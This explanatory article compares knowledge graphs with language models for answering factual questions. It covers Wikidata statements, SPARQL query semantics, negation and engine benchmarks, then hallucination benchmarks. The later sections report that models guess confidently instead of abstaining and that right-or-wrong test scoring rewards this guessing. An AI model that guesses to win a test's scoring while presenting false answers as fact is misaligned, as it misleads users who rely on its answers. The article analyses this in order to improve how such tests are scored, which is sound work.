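# Knowledge graphs and large language models for answering factual questions: where exact lookup still does better

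## What are a knowledge graph and a language model, and how does each hold a fact?

A knowledge graph is a database of statements that link identified things by named relations. For example, one statement links Caracas to Venezuela by the relation "country". A large language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. To get an answer from a graph, a person or a program writes a formal query, and the database matches it against the stored statements. This is exact lookup, so the same query on the same data gives the same set of answers. With a language model, the user types a question in ordinary words and the model generates a reply.

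A knowledge graph and a language model can give very different answers, even to a simple question such as "Which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America?" (The Turing Award is the best-known prize in computer science.) *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) includes the replies of three language models that were state of the art at the time. The first reply listed Adolfo Guzmán-Arenas, who never won the prize, as sharing it with Manuel Blum in 2002. The second listed Blum and Silvio Micali, but correctly gave Micali's country of birth as Italy, which should have excluded him. The third was that there were no such winners as of the model's last update.

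The only correct answer is Manuel Blum, who was born in Caracas and became a laureate in 1995. Later awards have not changed that. Charles Bennett, one of the two laureates for 2025, comes from New York, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Charles H. Bennett* page. The third reply was a false statement with a date attached, not an abstention, which would mean declining to answer or admitting ignorance. All three replies are now old and don't show how accurate a current model is. They are still useful examples, because each went wrong in a way that depends on how a language model holds facts.

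### Facts as statements

The basic unit of a graph is the triple: one statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. Hogan and colleagues draw a toy graph about Blum, and its geographical part comes down to three triples:

- Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas
- Caracas, part of, Venezuela
- Venezuela, part of, Latin America

No triple here connects Blum to Latin America directly. A query can still find him by following "born in" once and "part of" as often as needed. Or the graph's builders can add a rule that anyone born in a place was also born in whatever that place is part of, and software then derives the missing triple. A derived triple is right if the rule and the triples it was derived from are right.

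The words in those triples are there only for human readers. The database stores an identifier, a code that stands for exactly one thing, whatever names that thing has. In Wikidata, the free graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, the city of Caracas is Q1533 and Lou Donaldson's album *Caracas* is Q5037560. Because the codes differ, a triple about the city can't be confused with one about the album, even though the two labels are spelled identically. The city's English, Arabic and Japanese labels are all attached to the same code. Wikidata never reuses an identifier, even after editors delete the item it stood for.

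Relations, which Wikidata calls properties, have identifiers too ("place of birth" is P19). Each property also has a data type, which fixes the kind of value it can take. A population must be a quantity, a postal code must be a string of characters, and a place of birth must be another item in the graph. Data types matter a good deal for answering questions because software can only sort people by age, or count those under fifty, if it can rely on every date of birth being a date.

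Plenty of facts do not fit in three slots. Take the marriage of the actors George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst, which began in 1960 and ended in divorce five years later. As a bare triple it shrinks to Scott, spouse, Dewhurst, and a reader would conclude that they stayed married. Wikidata deals with this through qualifiers, extra data that editors attach to a statement. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use a compact notation in which the main triple stands in round brackets and its qualifiers follow in square ones. The marriage then looks like this:

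(George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) [start time: 1960, end time: 1965, end cause: divorce]

Some qualifiers only add detail, but others restrict where or when a statement is true, and leaving those out makes the statement false. Falquet and Aljalbout give the example of a web address that is IBM's official website only for Germany. They counted about 1.62 billion statements in Wikidata on 1 January 2025, and roughly 20% of them had at least one qualifier, which the bare triple leaves out.

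RDF, the basic standard for triples, has no slot for a qualifier. The usual workaround is to give the statement its own identifier and attach further triples to it, such as (this marriage statement, start time, 1960). This is one reason counts of Wikidata's size can look contradictory. In 2025 it held about 1.6 billion statements but some 16 billion triples, because qualifiers, references and labels in hundreds of languages also become triples.

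The last two parts of a Wikidata statement are its references and its rank. The references give the statement's provenance by pointing to the source that backs it. The rank is normal, preferred or deprecated. Editors use "preferred" for the most current or best supported value and "deprecated" for one that is known to be wrong but worth keeping on file. Ranks are needed because something like the population of Rome can have many values. One figure is 2,651,040, an estimate for 2010 from the Italian statistics institute, and other years and methods give other figures. Wikidata can hold all of them, each with its date, method and source. Library Carpentry, a project that teaches data skills to librarians, defines a statement as "a claim about an item". The word "claim" fits because exact lookup returns what the graph's editors have entered, including any mistakes they copied from a source.

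### What a missing statement means

Most public graphs follow the open-world assumption, which treats a statement missing from the graph as unknown, not false. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a graph that records Blum's Turing Award but does not list him as a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society that awards the prize. A reader cannot tell from the graph alone whether Blum is not a Fellow or nobody has recorded that he is.

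Exact lookup can also mislead when data is missing. If Wikidata had no place of birth for Blum, a correct query for laureates born in Latin America would return nothing, and a careless reader would draw the same false conclusion as from the third model's reply. Unlike that reply, the empty result means only that the data records no laureate as born there.

Wikidata lets editors close some of these gaps. They can record that a property has no value, as with the countries that share a land border with Australia, or that a value exists but is unknown, as with the date the writer Ambrose Bierce died. Both differ from a missing entry, but an editor has to add them.

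### Facts in parameters

A language model contains nothing like these statements. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token given the ones before. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers set during training. The model predicts the next token of some existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. If the training text mentions Blum's birthplace often enough, "Caracas" becomes a likely continuation of "Manuel Blum was born in". But the adjustments for that fact are spread over a huge number of parameters, which also help to produce sentences about chemistry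 and football. The model has no table row for Blum's birthplace that someone could read and correct.

In *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Razniewski and colleagues use "parametric knowledge" for what a language model stores in its parameters and "explicit knowledge" for what texts and databases contain. They note that some parametric knowledge can be stated clearly, such as who was first on the moon, while some has no obvious way to be put into statements, such as a model's ability to judge whether a phrase sounds approving.

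In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model knows a fact by having it fill in a blank. A graph takes the query (Dante, born-in, X). A model gets the sentence "Dante was born in ___", and it counts as knowing the fact if it predicts "Florence". This definition is sensible, but it ties the fact to a wording. For some relations, a different template for the same question gave better or worse results, so the researchers treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models had stored. A graph doesn't have this problem once the query is written, because the result depends only on whether the triple is there.

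Suchanek and Luu, in *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, consider an aircraft manufacturer that keeps a database of parts. They think it would be a terrible idea to train a language model on the database and then throw the database away. A screw is either part of the aeroplane or it is not, and if a model gave each part a probability of 99%, thousands of parts could still be missing from an aircraft with millions of them. But parts would go missing only if the model were also right just 99% of the time. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% every time, and always outputs its most probable answer, makes no mistakes. Their other point seems stronger. There is no way to print a list of all the facts a model holds, so nobody can check them all before relying on the model.

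### With and without a search

Everything so far concerns closed-book answers, which a model generates from its parameters alone. Many products now give search-assisted answers instead, using a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Software retrieves web pages or documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input before the model generates its answer. The answer can then include facts that were rare in the training data or newer than it, and the reader may get a source to check.

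The model still generates the final answer, however, and that answer can be no better than what the search finds. Hogan and colleagues asked an assistant with search which ACM Fellows were born in Latin America. It reported searching five sites and named three people, including Blum. None of the three was on the ACM's official list, which had four Fellows under Latin America. (The list sorts Fellows by region, which may differ from place of birth, but anyone missing from the list entirely is a wrong answer either way.) Such failures can happen because the search misses the right page or the page holds the information in an image or table that the model handles badly.

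The assistant was more accurate when the researchers asked about Fellows from Europe. All five names it gave were correct. When they asked it to complete the list, it added none, although the ACM's own list had 201.

That reply shows why one number is not enough to score a list. Precision is the share of the returned answers that are correct, here 5 out of 5, or 100%. Recall is the share of all correct answers that are returned, here 5 out of 201, or about 2.5%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

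$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.025}{1 + 0.025} \approx 0.05$$

An ordinary average would have given 0.51, which looks respectable. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot score well by naming only a few safe answers or by naming everybody. The first two Turing Award replies have the opposite problem. Each names Blum and one person who does not belong, so precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 0.67. The third reply has a recall of zero.

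### From "things, not strings" to the "death knell"

The large public graphs developed around Wikipedia. DBpedia extracted its data from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles, while Freebase let volunteers enter structured data directly. Google bought Freebase in 2010 and drew on it for the Google Knowledge Graph, which it introduced in 2012 with the slogan "things, not strings". The slogan meant that a search for "Manuel Blum" should find the person and not just pages containing those two words. Wikidata opened in October 2012. In 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata, which had more than 123 million entries by October 2026.

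The suggestion that language models might do the same job dates largely from the 2019 experiment by Petroni and colleagues. Their best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and is tiny by present standards. On open-domain questions, it had the right word among its ten most probable answers 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a conventional system trained for the task. This was a surprise because nobody had trained BERT-large to answer questions. But the study compared the models with graphs that software had extracted from text, errors included, rather than with graphs that people had curated. The models also did very badly on some relations, especially those that link many subjects to many objects, such as awards and their winners.

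Suri, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models sounds the Death Knell of Knowledge Graphs*, argued that language models make knowledge graphs redundant. Their experiment falls far short of showing this. They ran medical terms from Reddit posts through a small BERT-type model and showed that synonyms end up close together. For example, "T2 diabetes" lies near the centre of the cluster for type 2 diabetes. They never asked the model for a fact, such as which drug treats which disease. People had to help group the terms, and the labels for judging the result came from SNOMED CT, which Suri and colleagues themselves describe as a knowledge graph. In their conclusion, they limit the claim to tasks that involve finding synonyms.

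The usual reply is that the two technologies complement each other. Suchanek and Luu would leave exact items to structured data, and language and general knowledge to the models. Pan and colleagues expect both to coexist, with some uses favouring a store that people can inspect and others a model that they cannot. Hogan and colleagues say the view that graphs are obsolete is unjustified, and report a growing consensus for combining the two. Some proponents of this case have a stake in it, since Suchanek helped build the graph YAGO and Vrandečić works for the foundation that hosts Wikidata. The case also rests mostly on how each technology stores facts, and much less on trials comparing the two.

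## How does a graph query compute its answer, and what does determinism guarantee?

We can answer the question about Turing Award winners born in Latin America by hand, using the ten-triple graph below and the steps a database would take. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali are real laureates. Ana Ruiz is a fictional laureate born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, but nobody has entered her birthplace in the graph.

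- Blum, award, Turing Award
- Micali, award, Turing Award
- Ruiz, award, Turing Award
- Blum, born in, Caracas
- Micali, born in, Palermo
- Caracas, part of, Venezuela
- Maracaibo, part of, Venezuela
- Venezuela, part of, Latin America
- Palermo, part of, Italy
- Italy, part of, Europe

In SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs made of triples, the question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
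  ?person :award   :TuringAward .
  ?person :bornIn  ?place .
  ?place  :partOf+ :LatinAmerica .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. Each line inside the braces is a pattern, a triple with at least one variable. The plus sign means "one or more times", so the last pattern matches places that are part of Latin America either directly or through a country or province. On Wikidata, the same query would use codes instead of readable names.

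*SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, sets the rules for matching a query to a graph. A group of patterns matches if replacing its variables with actual entities or values gives triples that are all in the graph. Each such replacement is one solution, and the engine (the software that runs the query) must return every solution.

### From patterns to rows

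Taken separately, the three patterns match these rows:

| Pattern | Matching rows |
|---|---|
| ?person, award, Turing Award | Blum; Micali; Ruiz |
| ?person, born in, ?place | Blum and Caracas; Micali and Palermo |
| ?place, part of (one or more times), Latin America | Venezuela; Caracas; Maracaibo |

The engine then joins the rows. It combines two rows if they have the same value for every variable they share, and otherwise discards the pair. With Ω for a collection of rows and μ for a single row, the join is:

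$$\Omega_1 \bowtie \Omega_2 = \{\, \mu_1 \cup \mu_2 : \mu_1 \in \Omega_1,\ \mu_2 \in \Omega_2,\ \mu_1 \text{ and } \mu_2 \text{ agree on all shared variables} \,\}$$

Three award rows and two birthplace rows make six pairs. The names match in only two of them, Blum's and Micali's, so Ruiz, who has no birthplace row, drops out. The engine then compares the two birthplaces, Caracas for Blum and Palermo for Micali, with the three places in Latin America. Only Caracas is among them, so one row remains. The query selects only the person, so the answer is Blum.

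Every step of the query was correct, but the answer omits Ruiz. In this invented example, two laureates were born in Latin America and the query returned only one of them, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

To count the laureates instead of naming them, a user replaces the first line with `SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?person) AS ?n) WHERE {`. The engine finds the same row and returns 1. A reader who knows the field might notice that Ruiz is missing from a list of names, but the count includes no names to check.

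COUNT needs DISTINCT here because it otherwise counts rows. If two sources disagree about Blum's birthplace and an editor enters Maracaibo as a second one, the patterns match once for each city, and the result without DISTINCT would be 2. But removing duplicates can also give a wrong answer. In a W3C example, an order contains two items that cost 5 each. Adding up the rows gives the correct total of 10, while dropping the repeated 5 first would give 5.

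### Who was not born in Latin America?

To find the other laureates, a user might write this:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :award :TuringAward .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?person :bornIn  ?place .
    ?place  :partOf+ :LatinAmerica .
  }
}
```

The engine checks each laureate against the inner patterns. It finds that Blum was born in Caracas, so it removes him. Micali was born in Palermo, which no chain of "part of" links connects to Latin America, so he stays. Ruiz has no birthplace in the graph, so the inner patterns have no match and she stays too. The query returns Micali and Ruiz, but Ruiz is a wrong answer.

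NOT EXISTS tests whether the graph contains a match and treats a missing match as a "no", which computer scientists call negation as failure. This works well for a company's payroll, where anyone not listed isn't on the staff. But NOT EXISTS works the same way on graphs that follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact may still be true. W3C gives an example with two people, of whom only Alice has a recorded name. A correctly working engine returns Bob when asked for people without a name, even though his identifier suggests that he is called Bob.

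Gaps in the data affect the two queries in opposite ways. The query for laureates born in Latin America only looks for triples that are present. Adding triples can give it more answers but can never take one away. If a graph G is part of a fuller graph G′, then

$$Q(G) \subseteq Q(G').$$

So a missing triple makes this list too short, but everyone on it belongs there as long as the stored triples are true. A query with NOT EXISTS doesn't have this guarantee, because a new triple can remove an answer. Ruiz disappears from the list of laureates born elsewhere once someone enters her birthplace. Until then, that list has 100% recall and 50% precision.

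A more careful query requires a birthplace first and only then tests the region:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :award  :TuringAward .
  ?person :bornIn ?place .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?place :partOf+ :LatinAmerica . }
}
```

This returns only Micali. Ruiz is now on neither list. There are three laureates and each list has one, so one birthplace must be missing. But the repair covers only missing birthplaces. If the triple linking Venezuela to Latin America were missing, Blum would appear among the laureates born elsewhere.

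SPARQL has another operator for negation, MINUS, and W3C shows that the two can give different results. Suppose a user mistypes `?person` as `?p` inside the braces of the original negative query. The query runs without an error message whichever operator it uses. With NOT EXISTS, the inner patterns test whether anybody was born in Latin America. Somebody was, so the engine removes every laureate and returns an empty list. With MINUS, the engine removes nobody because the inner and outer patterns no longer share a variable, so Blum appears as a laureate born outside Latin America.

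### What the definitions guarantee

Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. This alone isn't very useful, since a program that answered "Micali" to every question would be deterministic. Exact lookup is useful because SPARQL's published definition also specifies what the output must be.

The first guarantee, that the same query on the same data returns the same set of answers, has small exceptions, all of which users can avoid. The order of the rows is fixed only if the query includes ORDER BY. Without it, a query that asks for ten rows from a longer list can return a different ten next time. SPARQL also has a function that generates random numbers. Another function, SAMPLE, picks one value from a group, and W3C describes the values it returns as non-deterministic.

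For lists, the most important guarantee is completeness. The engine has to return every match in the graph, whether there is one or a hundred thousand. But the graph may be missing facts, and as Hogan and colleagues point out, users often can't tell whether a result includes every correct answer, which is also true of search engines and language models.

It is also possible to prove things about queries without running them. Hogan and colleagues use the example of "countries that are islands" and "islands that are countries". As queries, these differ only in the order of two patterns:

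```
?x :type :Country .   ?x :type :Island .
?x :type :Island .    ?x :type :Country .
```

The result of a join doesn't depend on which side comes first, so both queries return the same answers on any graph. This is equivalence, written Q₁(G) = Q₂(G) for every G. Containment is the weaker relation in which Q₁(G) ⊆ Q₂(G) for every G. For example, the answers to "countries that are islands" are always among the answers to "countries", because the narrower query has the same pattern plus one more condition. The reverse containment doesn't hold, because on a graph with the single triple (Chad, type, Country), "countries" returns Chad and "countries that are islands" returns nothing.

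For queries that only list triple patterns, an algorithm can test containment, meaning whether a broader query returns every answer of a narrower one on any graph. Containment holds exactly when the broader query's variables can be replaced, keeping the output variable in place, so that each of its patterns appears in the narrower query. No algorithm can decide every case for the full language, which includes negation. Engines rely on proofs of this kind all the time, because they reorder joins to save work and must be sure the answers stay the same.

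Language models provide no comparable guarantee. An operator can turn off a model's deliberate randomness, but as Hogan and colleagues note, nobody can tell from the wording of the two island questions whether the model will give the same list for both.

### The right answer to the wrong query

These guarantees do not ensure that a query expresses what its writer meant. If someone leaves out the plus sign after `:partOf` in the first query, the engine looks only for birthplaces linked directly to Latin America. Caracas is linked to Venezuela, so the engine returns an empty result, which is correct for the query as written but wrong for the user's question.

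Text can cause similar problems. In a W3C example, the data contain the word "cat" with a tag marking it as English. A search for "cat" without the tag finds nothing, because SPARQL treats the tagged and untagged words as different values.

Patel-Schneider's *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries* describes a further difficulty, specific to Wikidata. Its data contain each statement in a long form, with qualifiers and rank, and many statements also in a short form without them. Deprecated statements have no short form, and neither do statements of normal rank if there is a preferred one for the same subject and relation. This is convenient for someone who wants a city's current population. But if an editor has marked an actor's current marriage as preferred, a short-form query for all of the actor's spouses will miss the earlier ones.

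### Do real engines keep to the definition?

Different query engines usually, but not always, return the same answer to the same query on the same data. Patel-Schneider loaded all of Wikidata into four open-source engines and ran the same queries on each. All four deviated from the SPARQL standard somewhere. On 298 queries from the logs of Wikidata's public query service, MillenniumDB differed from the most common result 5 times, QLever 12, Blazegraph 14 and Virtuoso 30. Virtuoso often returned invalid duplicates for path queries, and Blazegraph had apparently lost some labels while loading the data. For most queries, Patel-Schneider compared only the number of rows, so two different lists of the same length would have counted as agreement.

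These are ordinary bugs, and people can find and fix them because the standard defines the correct result. The QLever and MillenniumDB teams released corrected versions during the benchmarking after Patel-Schneider reported problems.

In *ZKP-SPARQL*, Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari (2026) have the query engine's operator prove each result. For example, a bank might let outsiders query a private graph of accounts and transfers. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the data without revealing them. For each query, the system builds a separate check for every operation, such as a join or a filter, and combines the checks into one proof. A client can then verify that the answers are "all and only the solutions implied by the committed graph" without seeing the rest of the graph. The proof would still be valid if the bank had committed to false records.

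### What a query costs

A simple lookup is fast even in a very large graph because the query engine searches indexes instead of reading every triple. These indexes are copies of the triples sorted in different orders, for example by subject or by relation and object. Finding a place in a sorted list of 16 billion triples takes about 34 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part left to search.

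The time a join takes can depend heavily on where the engine starts. To find where Turing Award winners were born, an engine querying the full Wikidata can start with the award's winners and look up fewer than a hundred birthplaces. If it starts with everyone who has a recorded birthplace, it has to process millions of rows and discard nearly all of them. Both orders give the same answer, so engines estimate the size of each intermediate result and try to pick a fast order.

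A path such as `:partOf+` can match far more pairs than there are triples if both ends are variables. In a chain of 1,000 places, where each is part of the next, the path connects 499,500 pairs using only 999 triples.

Patel-Schneider's timings for the 298 logged queries show how much running time varies from query to query. The table gives the median and mean times under a ten-minute limit per query, and the number of queries that would have reached a 60-second limit.

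| Engine | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Queries reaching 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLever | 0.10 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Virtuoso | 0.46 | 14.6 | 13 |
| Blazegraph | 0.51 | 12.6 | 16 |
| MillenniumDB | 0.59 | 103.3 | 64 |

Half of the queries took well under a second on every engine, while a small number took up most of the total time. The tests ran on one fast machine, with one query at a time and data that did not change. A public service handles many users and constant edits, so its queries would probably take longer.

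Hogan and colleagues write that a request to a language model takes orders of magnitude more computation than a comparable graph query. Even to name the capital of Venezuela, a model has to run on a large set of graphics processors, while most graph queries need a single core of an ordinary processor. Their claim is plausible for simple lookups, but they give no measurements of time or energy.

If the benchmark machine drew 300 watts (an assumption, since Patel-Schneider did not report its power use), QLever's median query used roughly 31 joules, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in three seconds. The mean would be about 1,400 joules, or 44 times as much. The graph's energy advantage therefore depends heavily on the query, and it shrinks further if a language model has to write the query first.

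### The limits of Wikidata's public service

Most people who query Wikidata use the free Wikidata Query Service (WDQS), which runs on Blazegraph and cuts off queries after 60 seconds, though this limit is not exact. Staff explain in *WDQS*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, that several layers of software have their own time limits. Blazegraph can also start sending results before it has finished, which may keep a query running longer. According to one staff member, the only reliable way to detect a timeout is to examine the response. A program that doesn't do this might treat a partial list as complete.

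Wikidata's graph has also become too large for the query service's engine. According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, the graph was growing by a billion triples a year. Rebuilding it from exported data took one to two months, partly because the process could crash and have to restart. Wikimedia therefore split the query service in two on 9 May 2025, with scholarly articles in one graph and everything else in the other. Editors still work on a single Wikidata. Wikimedia kept one server running with the full graph for users who needed more time to adapt, and switched it off on 20 January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*.

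A graph query is guaranteed to return the same answer only if its data stays the same, and the division changed the data available at the service's main address. Before the division, a query for articles by Manuel Blum worked there. The same query now finds no scholarly articles, although the articles are still in Wikidata. To combine articles with other data, a user has to write a federated query, which fetches part of its data from the other service.

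Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, considers this too difficult in practice and knows of nobody who uses the scholarly graph. Bluerasberry works on Scholia, a website that builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata, and declares this interest. The Scholia team moved to a copy of the full graph on QLever and had to modify about 400 queries because Blazegraph uses its own variant of SPARQL. Copies can also be out of date. Patel-Schneider reports that the public MillenniumDB copy lagged by somewhat over a week and that the Virtuoso copy could lag by months.

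Wikimedia regards the division as a temporary measure until it can replace Blazegraph, which has had no maintainer since Amazon hired its developers. Patel-Schneider needed more than ten days and a second attempt to load Wikidata into Blazegraph, compared with about four and a half hours for QLever. A Wikimedia engineer reports in Wikimedia Phabricator's *better information on recent benchmarking + some comments* that six attempts all failed after running for between a few days and about three weeks.

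In spring 2026 the foundation's platform team recommended QLever as the replacement. Its proposal, Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS*, reports about one serious incident a week with the current service. The team found that QLever could load all of Wikidata and met or exceeded every performance target compared with Blazegraph, though it tested only a limited set of queries. One reader of Bluerasberry's article worried that the same problem might recur, since QLever comes from a university group with about five reasonably active contributors. Bluerasberry says the move is planned to finish in summer 2027, and a documentation task on Wikimedia Phabricator still described it as under way in August 2026.

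## How accurately do language models answer single factual questions?

The best language models now answer about four in five hard factual questions correctly without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the test with 79% correct. A year earlier, the best models answered 39% correctly.

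Software wrote the original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

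In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 39% to 79% understates how much models have improved.

### Why the most accurate model can also guess a lot

Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model. Let c, p, i and a be the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = c, \qquad \text{net score} = c - i, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

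Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67. Since its accuracy was 79%, about 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong. The other 9% were abstentions or partly correct. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

The hallucination rate is high despite an accuracy of 79% because it covers only the 21% of questions that Fable did not get right. Fable gave a wrong answer to more than half of those. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, 79 out of 91 (87%) were right.

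Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates on the test, about 4%. They must be a good deal less accurate than Fable. Fable, at different settings, had the top three net scores, the third of which was 64. For a model with a 4% hallucination rate to score no more than 64, its accuracy can be at most about 66%. So out of 100 questions, a Gemini 4 model gives between one and four wrong answers, against Fable's 12, but it fails to give the correct answer to at least 34.

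LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Suppose, for illustration, that it answers 5 of 100 questions correctly. It would then give wrong answers to 8% of the other 95, or 7.6, which is more than it gets right. Its hallucination rate would still be one seventh of Fable's, because it abstains on nearly everything. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

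Their results include a real example of this. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at its high setting, had 39% and 81%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, which gives net scores of roughly −6 and −10. Haiku scored higher, despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly, because it guessed much less often.

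### Where guessing comes from

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Training for prediction pushes a model towards calibration because badly matched probabilities make its predictions worse.

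Birthdays make the argument easier to follow. Suppose the training text has 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that 20% of further mentions would concern birthdays that the training text does not contain. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it has no information about those dates, and for each person there are 364 wrong ones and one right one. Nearly all the unseen birthdays it generates will be false. In general,

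$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts mentioned exactly once}}{\text{all mentions of facts}} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small corrections}.$$

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as false possibilities increasingly outnumber true ones. However, *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless there is a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

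The theorem covers only models straight after the first stage of training, and companies then train them further, partly to reduce such errors. It also gives no reason to expect a model to be wrong about arithmetic, or about facts that its training text repeats many times. And it doesn't show that every system must make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a program that never would, because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A knowledge graph works in much the same way, as long as its statements are true.

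The later training does not teach models to abstain. When the same researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine score answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want a high ranking have an incentive to produce models that guess.

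The arithmetic behind this takes one line. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1 - p), \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

λ is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a right answer earns one. When λ is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making if λ is 0. A 90% confidence threshold requires a penalty of 9 points, and a 75% threshold requires 3. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit their formula.

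Artificial Analysis's net score sets λ at 1, so the best policy is to answer whenever confidence is above 50%, even though this can produce a very high hallucination rate. For example, a model that is 60% confident on each of ten questions and answers them all will get about six right and four wrong, for a gain of two points. Its hallucination rate on these questions is 100%, because it answered wrongly, rather than declining, every time it didn't give the right answer. A model that declined all ten would have a hallucination rate of zero and score no points. Fable's 57% could therefore reflect either sound judgement about when to guess or overconfidence, and the three published figures aren't enough to tell which.

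As Jackson and colleagues describe the original test, the prompt tells a model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. But "confident" might mean 51% or 95% sure, so a model that is only fairly sure could either answer or abstain and still follow the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose that test makers state the penalty for a wrong answer in every question, so that all models use the same confidence threshold.

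The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points. Per 100 questions, Fable scores 79 − 12λ. A hypothetical Gemini 4 model that gets 60% right and, at a 4% hallucination rate, 1.6% wrong scores 60 − 1.6λ. The two scores are equal when λ is about 1.8, and above that the more cautious Gemini model scores higher. It would therefore be the better choice for checking drug doses, where a wrong figure is much worse than none, while Fable would be better for a pub quiz.

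### The same model with a different prompt

In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a change involving SimpleQA Verified, another widely used closed-book test, that shows how much instructions alone can alter a model's behaviour. The test is based on OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, correctly answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions.

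*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions because many were near-duplicates or had faulty answers. The original set had 119 questions asking when a Colombian municipality was founded. A typical remaining question asks which university gave David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). The researchers also dropped questions that three leading models of the time all answered correctly, so the test is harder than everyday use.

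Scores on the SimpleQA Verified benchmark have risen quickly. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 score of 55.6, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that by December, accuracy on all questions had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for the next version, Gemini 3 Pro.

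Epoch AI runs the test itself and reports only the percentage of correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as declining (λ = 0) and a model should always guess. Many models still declined some questions. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. Haiku therefore could not have scored more than 18%, however many of the answers it had learned.

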